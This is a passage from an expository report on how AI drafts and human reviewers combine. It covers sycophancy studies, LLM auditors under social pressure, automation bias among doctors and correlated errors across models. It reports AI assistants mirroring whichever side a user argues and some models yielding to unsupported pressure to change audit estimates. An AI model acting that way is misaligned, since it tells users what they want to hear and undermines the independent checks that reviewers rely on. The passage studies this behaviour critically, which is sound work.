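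The assistants also tended to side with the user. The researchers counted a claim as mirrored if the assistant endorsed it with a user who supported it and rejected it with a user who opposed it. When users stated their view and asked for the assistant's opinion, the median assistant mirrored 50% of the claims. When users argued their side without asking for an opinion, the median rose to 79%, and individual assistants ranged from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 95% for Llama 4 Maverick.

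A good argument should sometimes change an assistant's answer, especially on contested questions. But if the assistant accepts the case for a claim from one user and the case against it from another, its conclusion depends on who is asking. At the bank, an officer who argues that the half-empty shopping centre will soon attract tenants might get a lower loss estimate than a colleague who argues the opposite from the same file.

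### Pressure on an AI auditor

Under auditing standards, a client's disagreement is opinion, not evidence, so an auditor should not change an estimate in response unless documents support the client. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who measured prediction noise) tested whether nine current LLMs followed this principle when working on behalf of a senior associate at an audit firm.

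In one of the six cases, a client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. The client explained the gap with two payment plans, each accounting for $550,000 of it, but provided documents for only one. The evidence therefore supported $1.4 million. Across all the cases, the models reached the supported figure in 371 of 432 attempts. Wang continued each of those 371 attempts with messages from the partner in charge, a fellow associate or the client's chief financial officer. Each message called the estimate too high or too low, offered no evidence and asked the model to reconsider.

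When the CFO asked for a lower figure, which would make the client's profits look better, the models lowered their estimate in 2 of 371 trials. The six commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, also rarely lowered it for the partner or the fellow associate. They raised it more often, in 25% of trials when the partner asked and 19% when the associate did, compared with 4% when a neutral message asked them to confirm or revise the figure. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate for the partner in 2% of trials, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50%. Two of the three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lowered their estimates for the partner almost every time.

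The partner gave no reason for the review comment, and the file still supported the original figure. A higher reserve is more cautious, but the evidence supported it no better than a lower one. Professionals might still disagree about whether the comment should have had any influence, because under the standards a partner's review comment is a legitimate input.

Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion and the CFO hint at a job. In other versions, Wang replaced the hint with an irrelevant sentence to separate its effect from that of a longer message. The models gave way in 52 of 1,484 trials with a hint and 194 of 1,484 with the irrelevant sentence. When the CFO hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials.

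The irrelevant sentence had a large effect on one model. Qwen3.8 27B gave way to the partner's plain message in 87 of 96 trials (91%), but in only 42% when the message also mentioned that next month's team meeting would be in the fourth-floor conference room. The extra sentence happened to improve the result, but a meeting's location has no bearing on a client's reserves.

The auditing models resisted pressure much better than most of the assistants in the debates. The audit files supported a specific answer, the pressure was a single message without arguments, and the models were newer, but we can't tell from the two studies which of these differences explains the result. Human auditors in earlier experiments did give way to superiors and clients, although the superiors' instructions were more forceful.

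### Getting one's own first impression back

A reviewer can influence the AI's answer just by stating her own estimate. Suppose the credit officer skims the files and writes, "I make it about $46 million. What do you get?" Her guess is now part of the text the AI works from. Training may add to its influence, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer ones that agree with them. If the AI would have said $54 million to a neutral request but now says $48 million, she may take the close match as independent support. A colleague who first guessed $60 million could get equally convincing support for that figure.

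*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a trial with 70 doctors who diagnosed written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. One group formed their own diagnoses first, then pasted them into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the AI had not seen a doctor's diagnoses. The researchers ran this comparison after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and each percentage rests on 29 cases, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

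Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a doctor's notes affect AI diagnosis, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the notes included the correct diagnosis, the AI's list of diagnoses contained it 20.4 percentage points more often than when the AI worked alone, though some of this gain came from the AI copying the doctor's diagnosis. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the AI's list contained it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

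A doctor's notes can contain new evidence, such as something the doctor noticed while examining the patient, and the AI should use it. A guess based on the same written case adds no new facts, although an expert's guess may still deserve some weight. Because the AI presents the result as its own analysis, its agreement with the doctor looks to the reviewer like a second opinion.

A model that resists such influence can also be less likely to accept a valid correction. Lopez and colleagues also challenged the AI's diagnosis with doctors' arguments. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time a doctor argued for it, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on gave up a correct diagnosis 6–7% of the time, but accepted a correction only 26–28% of the time.

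Misleading notes from a doctor reduced the share of GPT-5's lists that contained the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The loss disappeared when the notes began by saying that the doctor was not confident, and good notes remained just as useful. The researchers also recommend getting the AI's answer before sharing one's own view, particularly with models that agree easily. This keeps the doctor's first impression out of the AI's answer, but a doctor who has not yet settled on a diagnosis may then start from the AI's diagnosis.

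## How do the AI's variations combine with the reviewer's deference?

The signed conclusion mixes the reviewer's view with the AI's, whichever comes first. Simple arithmetic shows when this mixture is steadier than the reviewer's own judgment and when it is worse. The numbers for the bank are illustrations, not estimates for any real bank.

### A weighted average of two judgments

Write *H* for the credit officer's own figure, *A* for the AI's and *D* for the one she signs. With her deference weight *w*, the earlier formula becomes:

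***D* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wA***

Suppose the bank gave the same portfolio to many officers, each with a fresh AI draft. The officers' own figures would vary with a standard deviation, σH, of $10 million. The AI's figure would vary with a standard deviation of $4 million from model noise (σm), as the five drafts did earlier, and $6 million from context noise (σc). If these three sources of variation are independent, their variances add. Multiplying a figure by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so:

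**Var(*D*) = *w*²(σm² + σc²) + (1 − *w*)²σH²**

With a weight of 0.8, the variance is 0.64 × (16 + 36) + 0.04 × 100, or 37.3, compared with 100 without the AI. The standard deviation of the signed figures falls from $10 million to about $6.1 million, so deference reduces noise here.

The combined variance is lower for two reasons. The AI's figures vary less than the officers', with a variance of 52 against 100, and independent errors partly cancel. When an officer's figure is too high, the AI's is as likely to be too low as too high, so the combined variance falls below even the AI's 52. The bank's figures are steadier, but nearly nine-tenths of their remaining variance comes from which AI draft an officer received.

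The formula supports the claim that noisy advice can still reduce noise if its errors are independent of the reviewer's and she gives it a suitable weight. This claim is weaker than the case for noise-free rules in *Noise*, but it suits LLMs better.

There is some evidence that experts vary more than AI. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025), scores for agreement with other experts' diagnoses varied more among the experts than for any language model tested, sometimes several times more. This supports the example's assumption about which variance is larger, but not the sizes it uses, because the spread in these scores isn't the same as the variation from rerunning one request. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple formulas can capture most individual magistrate judges' decisions, yet the judges sometimes differ substantially on similar defendants. A person can therefore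 be quite predictable and still add to the noise across a profession.

### When the AI is biased

If the officers are right on average but the AI's figure is too high by an average of *b*, the signed figures will be too high by an average of *wb*, which adds *w*²*b*² to the mean squared error. A bias of $8 million adds 41 and brings the error to 78, still better than the unaided 100. A bias of $12 million adds 92 and brings it to 129, which is worse than having no AI. The break-even point is a bias of about $9.9 million.

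The spread of the signed figures is the same in all these cases, so a noise audit would show the same improvement whether the AI had helped or done harm.

The officer could reduce the damage by deferring less. To find the weight that minimises the variance, write σA² for the AI's total variance, σm² + σc², and set the derivative of *w*²σA² + (1 − *w*)²σH² to zero. This gives *w*σA² = (1 − *w*)σH², and therefore:

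**best *w* = σH² / (σH² + σA²)**

In the example this is 100/152, or 0.66. If the AI is biased, adding *b*² to σA² in the same formula gives the weight that minimises the mean squared error.

| AI's bias ($ million) | Error at *w* = 0.8 | Best *w* | Error at best *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3 | 0.66 | 34.2 |
| 8 | 78.2 | 0.46 | 53.7 |
| 12 | 129.4 | 0.34 | 66.2 |

At the best weight, even the AI with a bias of $12 million reduces the officer's error below the unaided 100. Deference raises the error above 100 only when the weight exceeds twice the best value. With a bias of $12 million, that limit is 0.68, so an officer who defers at 0.8 would do better without the AI.

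Too little deference adds less error than too much in this example. With an unbiased AI, the error would be 44 at a weight of 0.4, not much above the 37 at 0.8. With a bias of $12 million, it would be 67 at 0.4 and 129 at 0.8. But the officer can't work out the best weight from the file, because she doesn't know the bias. To estimate it, the bank would have to compare the AI's past estimates with the losses on those loans.

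*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects that the idea of trading noise for bias, as a consistent AI might, conflicts with *Noise*, which treats the two as independent sources of error. Both ideas can be partly right, because squared bias and variance are separate terms in the formula, but the choice of *w* changes both.

The bank can also average several drafts. Wang, who measured prediction noise, points out that averaging lowers this noise without changing the expected answer. Averaging five drafts written from the same request would cut model noise from 16 to 3.2 and the variance of the signed figure from 37.3 to 29.1. If the request's wording and file order also varied between drafts, and the resulting errors were independent, that variance would fall to 10.7.

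### When the officer and the AI make related errors

The formula assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the officer's. Suppose instead that she mentions her first estimate in the request, and half of her error carries over into the AI's figure. If her estimate is $10 million too high, the AI's figure is $5 million higher than it would otherwise be.

Her own error now enters the signed figure twice. It has a weight of 0.2 through her own view and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through the AI's, for a total of 0.6. The variance is 0.36 × 100 + 33.3, or about 69. That is nearly double the original 37, although her deference hasn't changed.

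The typical gap between her figure and the AI's also shrinks, from $12.3 million to $8.8 million. The AI therefore seems to confirm her view more often while the signed figures become less reliable. She would still do better with the AI than without it unless more than about 77% of her error carried over.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) fits this pattern. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning.

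Even so, the chats brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be more agreeable, the decisions converged less but ended up no further apart than those of people who had no chat. An AI that partly repeats a person's view can therefore still move them away from it. The participants were not professionals signing off a file. Convergence doesn't prove that their decisions improved, but accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

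The officer and the AI can also make related errors without any conversation, because they read the same documents. An outdated valuation may mislead both. If their errors have correlation ρ, the variance increases by 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσAσH. A correlation of 0.5 raises it from 37 to 49. Changing the weight would not help, since 0.8 is almost exactly the best weight at that correlation. The AI alone would have a variance of 52, so the officer's own view now reduces the variance by only 3.

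*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. The AI adds less when its information overlaps more with what the person already knows, even if the person combines the two perfectly.

### When reviewers defer by different amounts

The example also assumes that every officer defers by the same amount. Rearranging the formula gives *D* = *H* + *w*(*A* − *H*), so a difference in *w* changes the signed figure in proportion to the gap between the two judgments. If *w* varies between officers independently of their figures and the AI's, this adds to the variance:

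**extra variance = Var(*w*) × average of (*A* − *H*)²**

Suppose half the officers give the AI's figure a weight of 0.6 and the other half sign it unchanged, a weight of 1. The average weight is still 0.8, and the variance of the weights is 0.04. With an unbiased AI, the average squared gap is 100 + 52 = 152, so the differences in weight add about 6 to the variance, raising the total to 43. A biased AI makes the gap larger, so differences in deference add more variance.

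The effect is much bigger if officers accept or reject the AI's figure outright. An officer who signs the AI's figure 80% of the time and her own figure otherwise also gives the AI an average weight of 0.8, but the variance of that weight is 0.16, which raises the total by 24, to 62. Her errors and the AI's no longer offset each other, because each signed figure contains only one of the two. With a bias of $8 million, the mean squared error would be 113, compared with 78 for an officer who always takes the weighted average. With the same AI and the same average deference, an officer can therefore do better or worse than she would with no AI, depending on whether she averages the two figures or chooses between them.

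Judges who receive risk scores for defendants differ in how much they use them. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Virginia varied widely in whether and how they followed algorithmic recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* also describes wide variation and notes that judges often ignore the recommendations. An overall compliance rate can hide this variation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time. Every judge could have followed seven recommendations in ten, or some could have followed all of them while others followed few. If the judges differed in this way, a defendant's outcome would depend more on which judge heard the case.

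### When errors survive several steps

Professional conclusions usually rest on a chain of steps. For each loan, the AI has to find the amount owed, check any guarantee, value the security and estimate the chance of default. Suppose it makes a material error in each step with probability *p*, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, and there are *n* steps. An uncaught error occurs in any one step with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the chance that at least one error survives is:

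**1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ**

Take ten steps with a 5% chance of error in each.

| Catch rate | Chance that at least one error survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

The reviewer must catch nine out of ten errors to bring the risk for the whole analysis down to the AI's error rate for a single step.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky, and that any surviving error spoils the conclusion. Real errors are often related. If the AI confuses two companies with similar names, it may get the guarantee, the security and the default risk wrong together. For a given error rate per step, this clustering means that fewer analyses contain errors, but those that do tend to contain several. Later steps can also expose earlier mistakes, for example by producing an impossible total.

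Errors can also carry over from one review to the next. Suppose the AI and the officer both look at last quarter's signed figure, and half of its error persists into the new one. If each quarter also adds a fresh error with a variance of 37.3, the total variance builds up to 37.3/(1 − 0.5²), or about 50. If 80% of each error persists, it builds up to 104, slightly more than if the officer had worked without the AI or the old figure.

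The figures would nevertheless look more stable. Errors alone would typically change the signed figure by $8.6 million from one quarter to the next with no carry-over, but by only $6.4 million with 80% carry-over.

### When many reviewers use the same system

The calculation so far covers one signed figure. Regulators, investors and managers often look at many, so it matters which errors the reviewers share.

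Suppose 100 officers assess the same portfolio. Each runs the AI separately and gets different model noise, but they all use the bank's standard template and so share the context error from its wording and order. If each officer has a deference weight of 0.8, the variance between their figures is 0.04 × 100 from their own views plus 0.64 × 16 from model noise, or about 14. Without the AI, it would be 100.

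Averaging the 100 figures almost eliminates this individual noise but leaves the template's shared error, which has a variance of 0.64 × 36, or about 23. Unaided officers have no shared error in this example, so the variance of their average would be 100/100, or 1. The AI makes each officer's figure more accurate but their average much less accurate. With these numbers, even a group of four officers would produce a better average without the AI.

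The aided officers agree more closely with each other, typically differing from their group's average by $3.8 million, compared with $10 million for unaided officers. But their average is typically off by $4.8 million, compared with $1 million for the unaided group, before counting any bias in the AI. Someone who took closer agreement as evidence of accuracy would therefore trust the aided officers' figures more, even though those figures are less reliable as a group.

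### Do different AI systems make different errors?

Several studies find that different AI systems' mistakes overlap a great deal, so having reviewers use different systems would reduce the problem of shared error less than if those mistakes were unrelated.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would be worth as much as *k* correlated ones:

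**effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)**

For the nine models, it gives about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent models would have made the answer nearly certain. Answers were scored against the majority vote of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

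Legal questions give a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. It also finds that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

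Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, it is:

***p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of accepting a lapsed guarantee as valid. If their errors were independent, both would accept it 1% of the time. That rate would rise to 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and to 3.3% if the correlation were 0.26.

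Gorbett and colleagues measured those average correlations within and between model families, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. Joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them, and with a second method it rose slightly. In their data, a model's error rate mattered more than its family. A bank that wants a second AI opinion may therefore gain more from an accurate model than from one in a different family.

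A forecasting study adds evidence on whether shared errors reach people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human range comes from other research. Errors on yes-or-no questions also correlate whenever an event surprises everyone, even if forecasters reasoned independently.

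Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but both were moving towards the truth. Once he accounted for this, he found no significant influence from the models, and the forecasts did not become less varied. The study is weak evidence about professionals who receive an AI draft with every file, because it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and because many Metaculus users are experienced forecasters who were more accurate than the models.

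### Does AI advice make professionals agree more?

Medical studies show that AI assistance can make reviewers agree with each other more. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), agreement between pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76 with AI assistance, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their confidence also rose, from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10. *iSight* (2026), a study of tissue staining, found a smaller rise in agreement, from 0.63 to 0.70, after pathologists saw an AI's predictions and could revise their answers.

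The pathologists in *iSight* became more accurate as well as more uniform, reaching 70%, 60% and 56% on three tasks. The AI alone scored 79%, 70% and 68%, so they would have done better still by deferring to it every time.

Agreement can also rise without a clear gain in accuracy. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) compared people who labelled ambiguous videos with and without AI suggestions. Their agreement with each other was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without, but their agreement with a six-person consensus was almost the same, at 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without. That consensus is a poor test of accuracy because it included the labels being judged.

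*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) shows that whether AI help appears to improve accuracy can depend on the standard used to measure it. Specialists counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings, a task on which they often disagree. In the best-performing arrangement, the spread of their counts relative to the average fell from 0.47 to 0.35 with AI help. The assisted specialists were significantly more accurate than those working alone when measured against the scoring standard used to train the AI, but not when measured against the specialists' own consensus. The AI had moved them towards its training standard, and whether this removed noise or introduced a bias depends on whether that standard is right.

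Evidence on how often judges follow advice does not show whether the advice makes their decisions more alike. A risk score gives judges a common starting point, but they differ widely in how much they defer to it, which works against consistency.

### What researchers have measured

The formula is an illustration. Researchers have measured several of its quantities separately, but no study described here measured all of them for the same professionals on the same task.

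*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of pass-through. In the study, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, then saw one of two AI recommendations, assigned at random, and could revise their choices. Two GPT models had produced the recommendations from identical information, but one was aggressive and the other conservative.

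About 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. Roughly a fifth of participants changed nothing, and those who revised typically moved about halfway towards the advice. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect. The participants were savers, not investment professionals, but the result shows that an arbitrary choice of model can change how much risk people take. A trial covered later, which randomised an AI agent's preferences, measures this pass-through among experts.

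Estimates of *w* also depend on the method. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised their forecasts after seeing advice. Averaging how far each person moved toward the advice gave weights of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting one formula to all the forecasts gave 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal AI. The averages leave out cases where the advice was close to the original forecast and count every other revision equally, whereas a fitted formula can give more influence to cases where the two were far apart. All these weights are below the 0.8 used in the bank example for a heavily deferring reviewer.

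Differences in the AI's output can also have almost no effect on the reviewer's decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run during a real admissions cycle at a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models scored applicants from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), an effect that could easily be due to chance.

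This is good evidence against heavy deference in that office, but it doesn't show that the scores had no influence. The result is compatible with an increase of up to about one percentage point in the admission rate, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The scores typically differed by one or two points, and the university used them as a rough signal alongside essays and recommendation letters. That differs from giving an officer a finished memo with a figure ready to sign.

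### Where the formula fails

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates towards it, but they did not improve on average. No fixed weight in the weighted-average formula can describe this result, because under that formula a modest step towards a more accurate source should reduce the average error.

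Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that together explain this. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, 0.26 compared with 0.87 for their own, when the correct weight for both is 1. These weights apply to the strength of evidence, not to a final figure, so they aren't values of *w*. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had examined the same X-ray.

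The second mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a faint shadow has made a radiologist moderately suspicious, and the AI gives a 40% chance of disease because of the same shadow. She may count the shadow twice and become more suspicious, although a prediction of only 40% should have reassured her. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, while correct use of the information would have lowered them. AI assistance helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The right adjustment therefore changes from case to case, so a bank would not correct the double counting by telling its officers to "give the AI more weight".

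The formula also fails for conclusions that can't be averaged. A loan either has a valid guarantee or it doesn't, and a reviewer has to accept or reject the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for this situation. Let *p*H and *p*AI be the probabilities that the human and the AI are right. The hit rate, HR, is how often the person takes correct advice after being wrong, and the false alarm rate, FAR, is how often she takes wrong advice after being right. If the two make errors independently, her final accuracy is:

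***p*H*p*AI + *p*H(1 − *p*AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *p*H)*p*AI·HR**

The first term covers cases where the reviewer and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where she correctly keeps her own answer, and the third covers cases where she correctly switches to the AI's. If both are wrong, her final answer is also wrong.

Suppose the officer would judge 70% of guarantees correctly on her own, and the AI 80%. If she switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, her accuracy is 78%. Both are right in 56% of cases, she keeps her own correct answer in 2.8%, and she switches to the AI's correct answer in 19.2%. If she takes 80% of the correct advice but only 40% of the wrong advice, her accuracy rises to 84%.

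An officer who blindly averages her own numerical estimate with the AI's can be more accurate than either, because errors in opposite directions cancel. When the answer is yes or no, blind deference can never make her more accurate than the AI alone, which is right 80% of the time here. She improves on it only if she is more likely to reject its wrong answers than its right ones.

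## How often do professionals catch a wrong recommendation?

Researchers usually test whether professionals reject an AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones by having them judge cases with known answers. Each case comes with a recommendation that the professionals believe is an AI's, and the researchers deliberately make some wrong. They then measure the catch rate on the cases with wrong recommendations.

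A catch rate needs a baseline, because a doctor who gets a hard case wrong after bad advice might have got it wrong anyway. Some researchers have participants judge every case twice, once alone and once with the AI. Others randomly assign participants to groups that see different advice. Comparing bad advice with good advice usually gives a bigger difference than comparing bad advice with none, because good advice improves people's judgments.

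Average accuracy can be high even when the catch rate is low. Suppose the credit officer reviews 1,000 loan guarantees and would judge 80% of them correctly on her own. The AI judges 950 correctly. With its help, she gets 931 of those 950 right, but only 15 of the 50 that the AI got wrong. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 94.6%, so the bank is better off. But she catches only 30% of the AI's errors. If her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would have judged about 80% of those 50 guarantees correctly on her own. Doubling her catch rate would raise her overall accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points, a gain that a trial with a few hundred cases would probably fail to detect.

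### Early reviews and the mammography experiment

In a 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice. They found rates of 6–11% across several medical fields, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Rosbach and colleagues also credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with an estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely, though the figure may come from Goddard's review. The increase is relative, so a doctor who would get 20% of cases wrong working alone would get about 25% wrong after bad advice.

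Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in a mammography experiment published in 2023 and described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

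| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The mammography figures compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar benefit from training among nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The tool's wrong diagnoses influenced people with more clinical training much less, but still influenced them.

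Those radiologists made commission errors. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that measured omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This drop is better evidence of harm because it is measured against unaided reading, but the study had only ten readers and its test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors.

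### When experts switch from right to wrong

Rosbach and colleagues applied Goddard's measure to 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, then estimated again with an AI's help at least two weeks later. The AI was a working model trained on one set of breast cancer images and also applied to images from other sources. The researchers did not plant its errors. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for one type of DNA test.

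In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold that mattered for the test. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to the right side. The AI's help therefore led to slightly more wrong answers about the threshold, even though it reduced the average error of the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12.

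The 7% is a share of all the judgments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, which could not produce a negative consultation. It therefore doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images, and the experts alone were right on 80% of those. Then in 112 judgments an expert who was right at first would have received wrong advice, and the experts would have switched to the wrong answer in 34% of them. So the 7% can't be compared directly with the mammography figures.

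Some of the switches may have been occasion noise rather than an effect of the AI, because a change from 24% to 26% is enough to cross the threshold. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so it didn't measure how often participants would have switched anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a version of the weighted-average formula to the estimates, which gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate a weight of 0.55. The AI's figure had less influence when it was less accurate, but it still had some, so the experts could partly tell good advice from bad.

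### Doctors advised by a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. The doctors, recruited from medical institutions in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, while the rest could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All could also use conventional resources, and none had to look at the AI's recommendations.

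Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group given unmodified recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

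These averages include the three cases on which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where the doctors given flawed advice would have overcome the planted error and put the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time. They would have got the rest wrong despite their training and their freedom to ignore the AI.

Sánchez points out that every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without AI. Sound recommendations may have raised the comparison group's scores, in which case part of the 14-point gap reflects that help rather than harm from wrong recommendations. This part may be small, judging by a trial by Goh and colleagues in Sánchez's review. In that trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, and access to GPT-4 raised their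 median score from 74% to only 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cases and doctors were different, so this is only a rough guide to how much sound advice helped in Pakistan.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has the effect Qazi and colleagues found. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may follow it too. An experiment in Sánchez's review supports them. Researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount.

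The objection weakens the claim that doctors trust machines too much. To show that, Qazi and colleagues would have needed another group that received the same wrong diagnoses from a person. The objection matters less for sign-off. A hospital that gives doctors an AI draft for every patient needs to know how many wrong drafts they approve, even if they would approve just as many from a colleague. But the objection does affect the choice of remedy, because teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI may achieve little if they tend to follow any plausible advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design to test a different remedy.

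*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Twenty-eight doctors at a Chinese hospital, from those just past residency to consultant haematologists, each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. They diagnosed each patient unaided, then again after seeing ChatGPT-o1's list of ten possible diagnoses, and again after reading its reasoning. With the list, the less experienced doctors improved until their scores no longer differed significantly from the specialists'. The specialists did not improve significantly. Reading the reasoning added no significant improvement.

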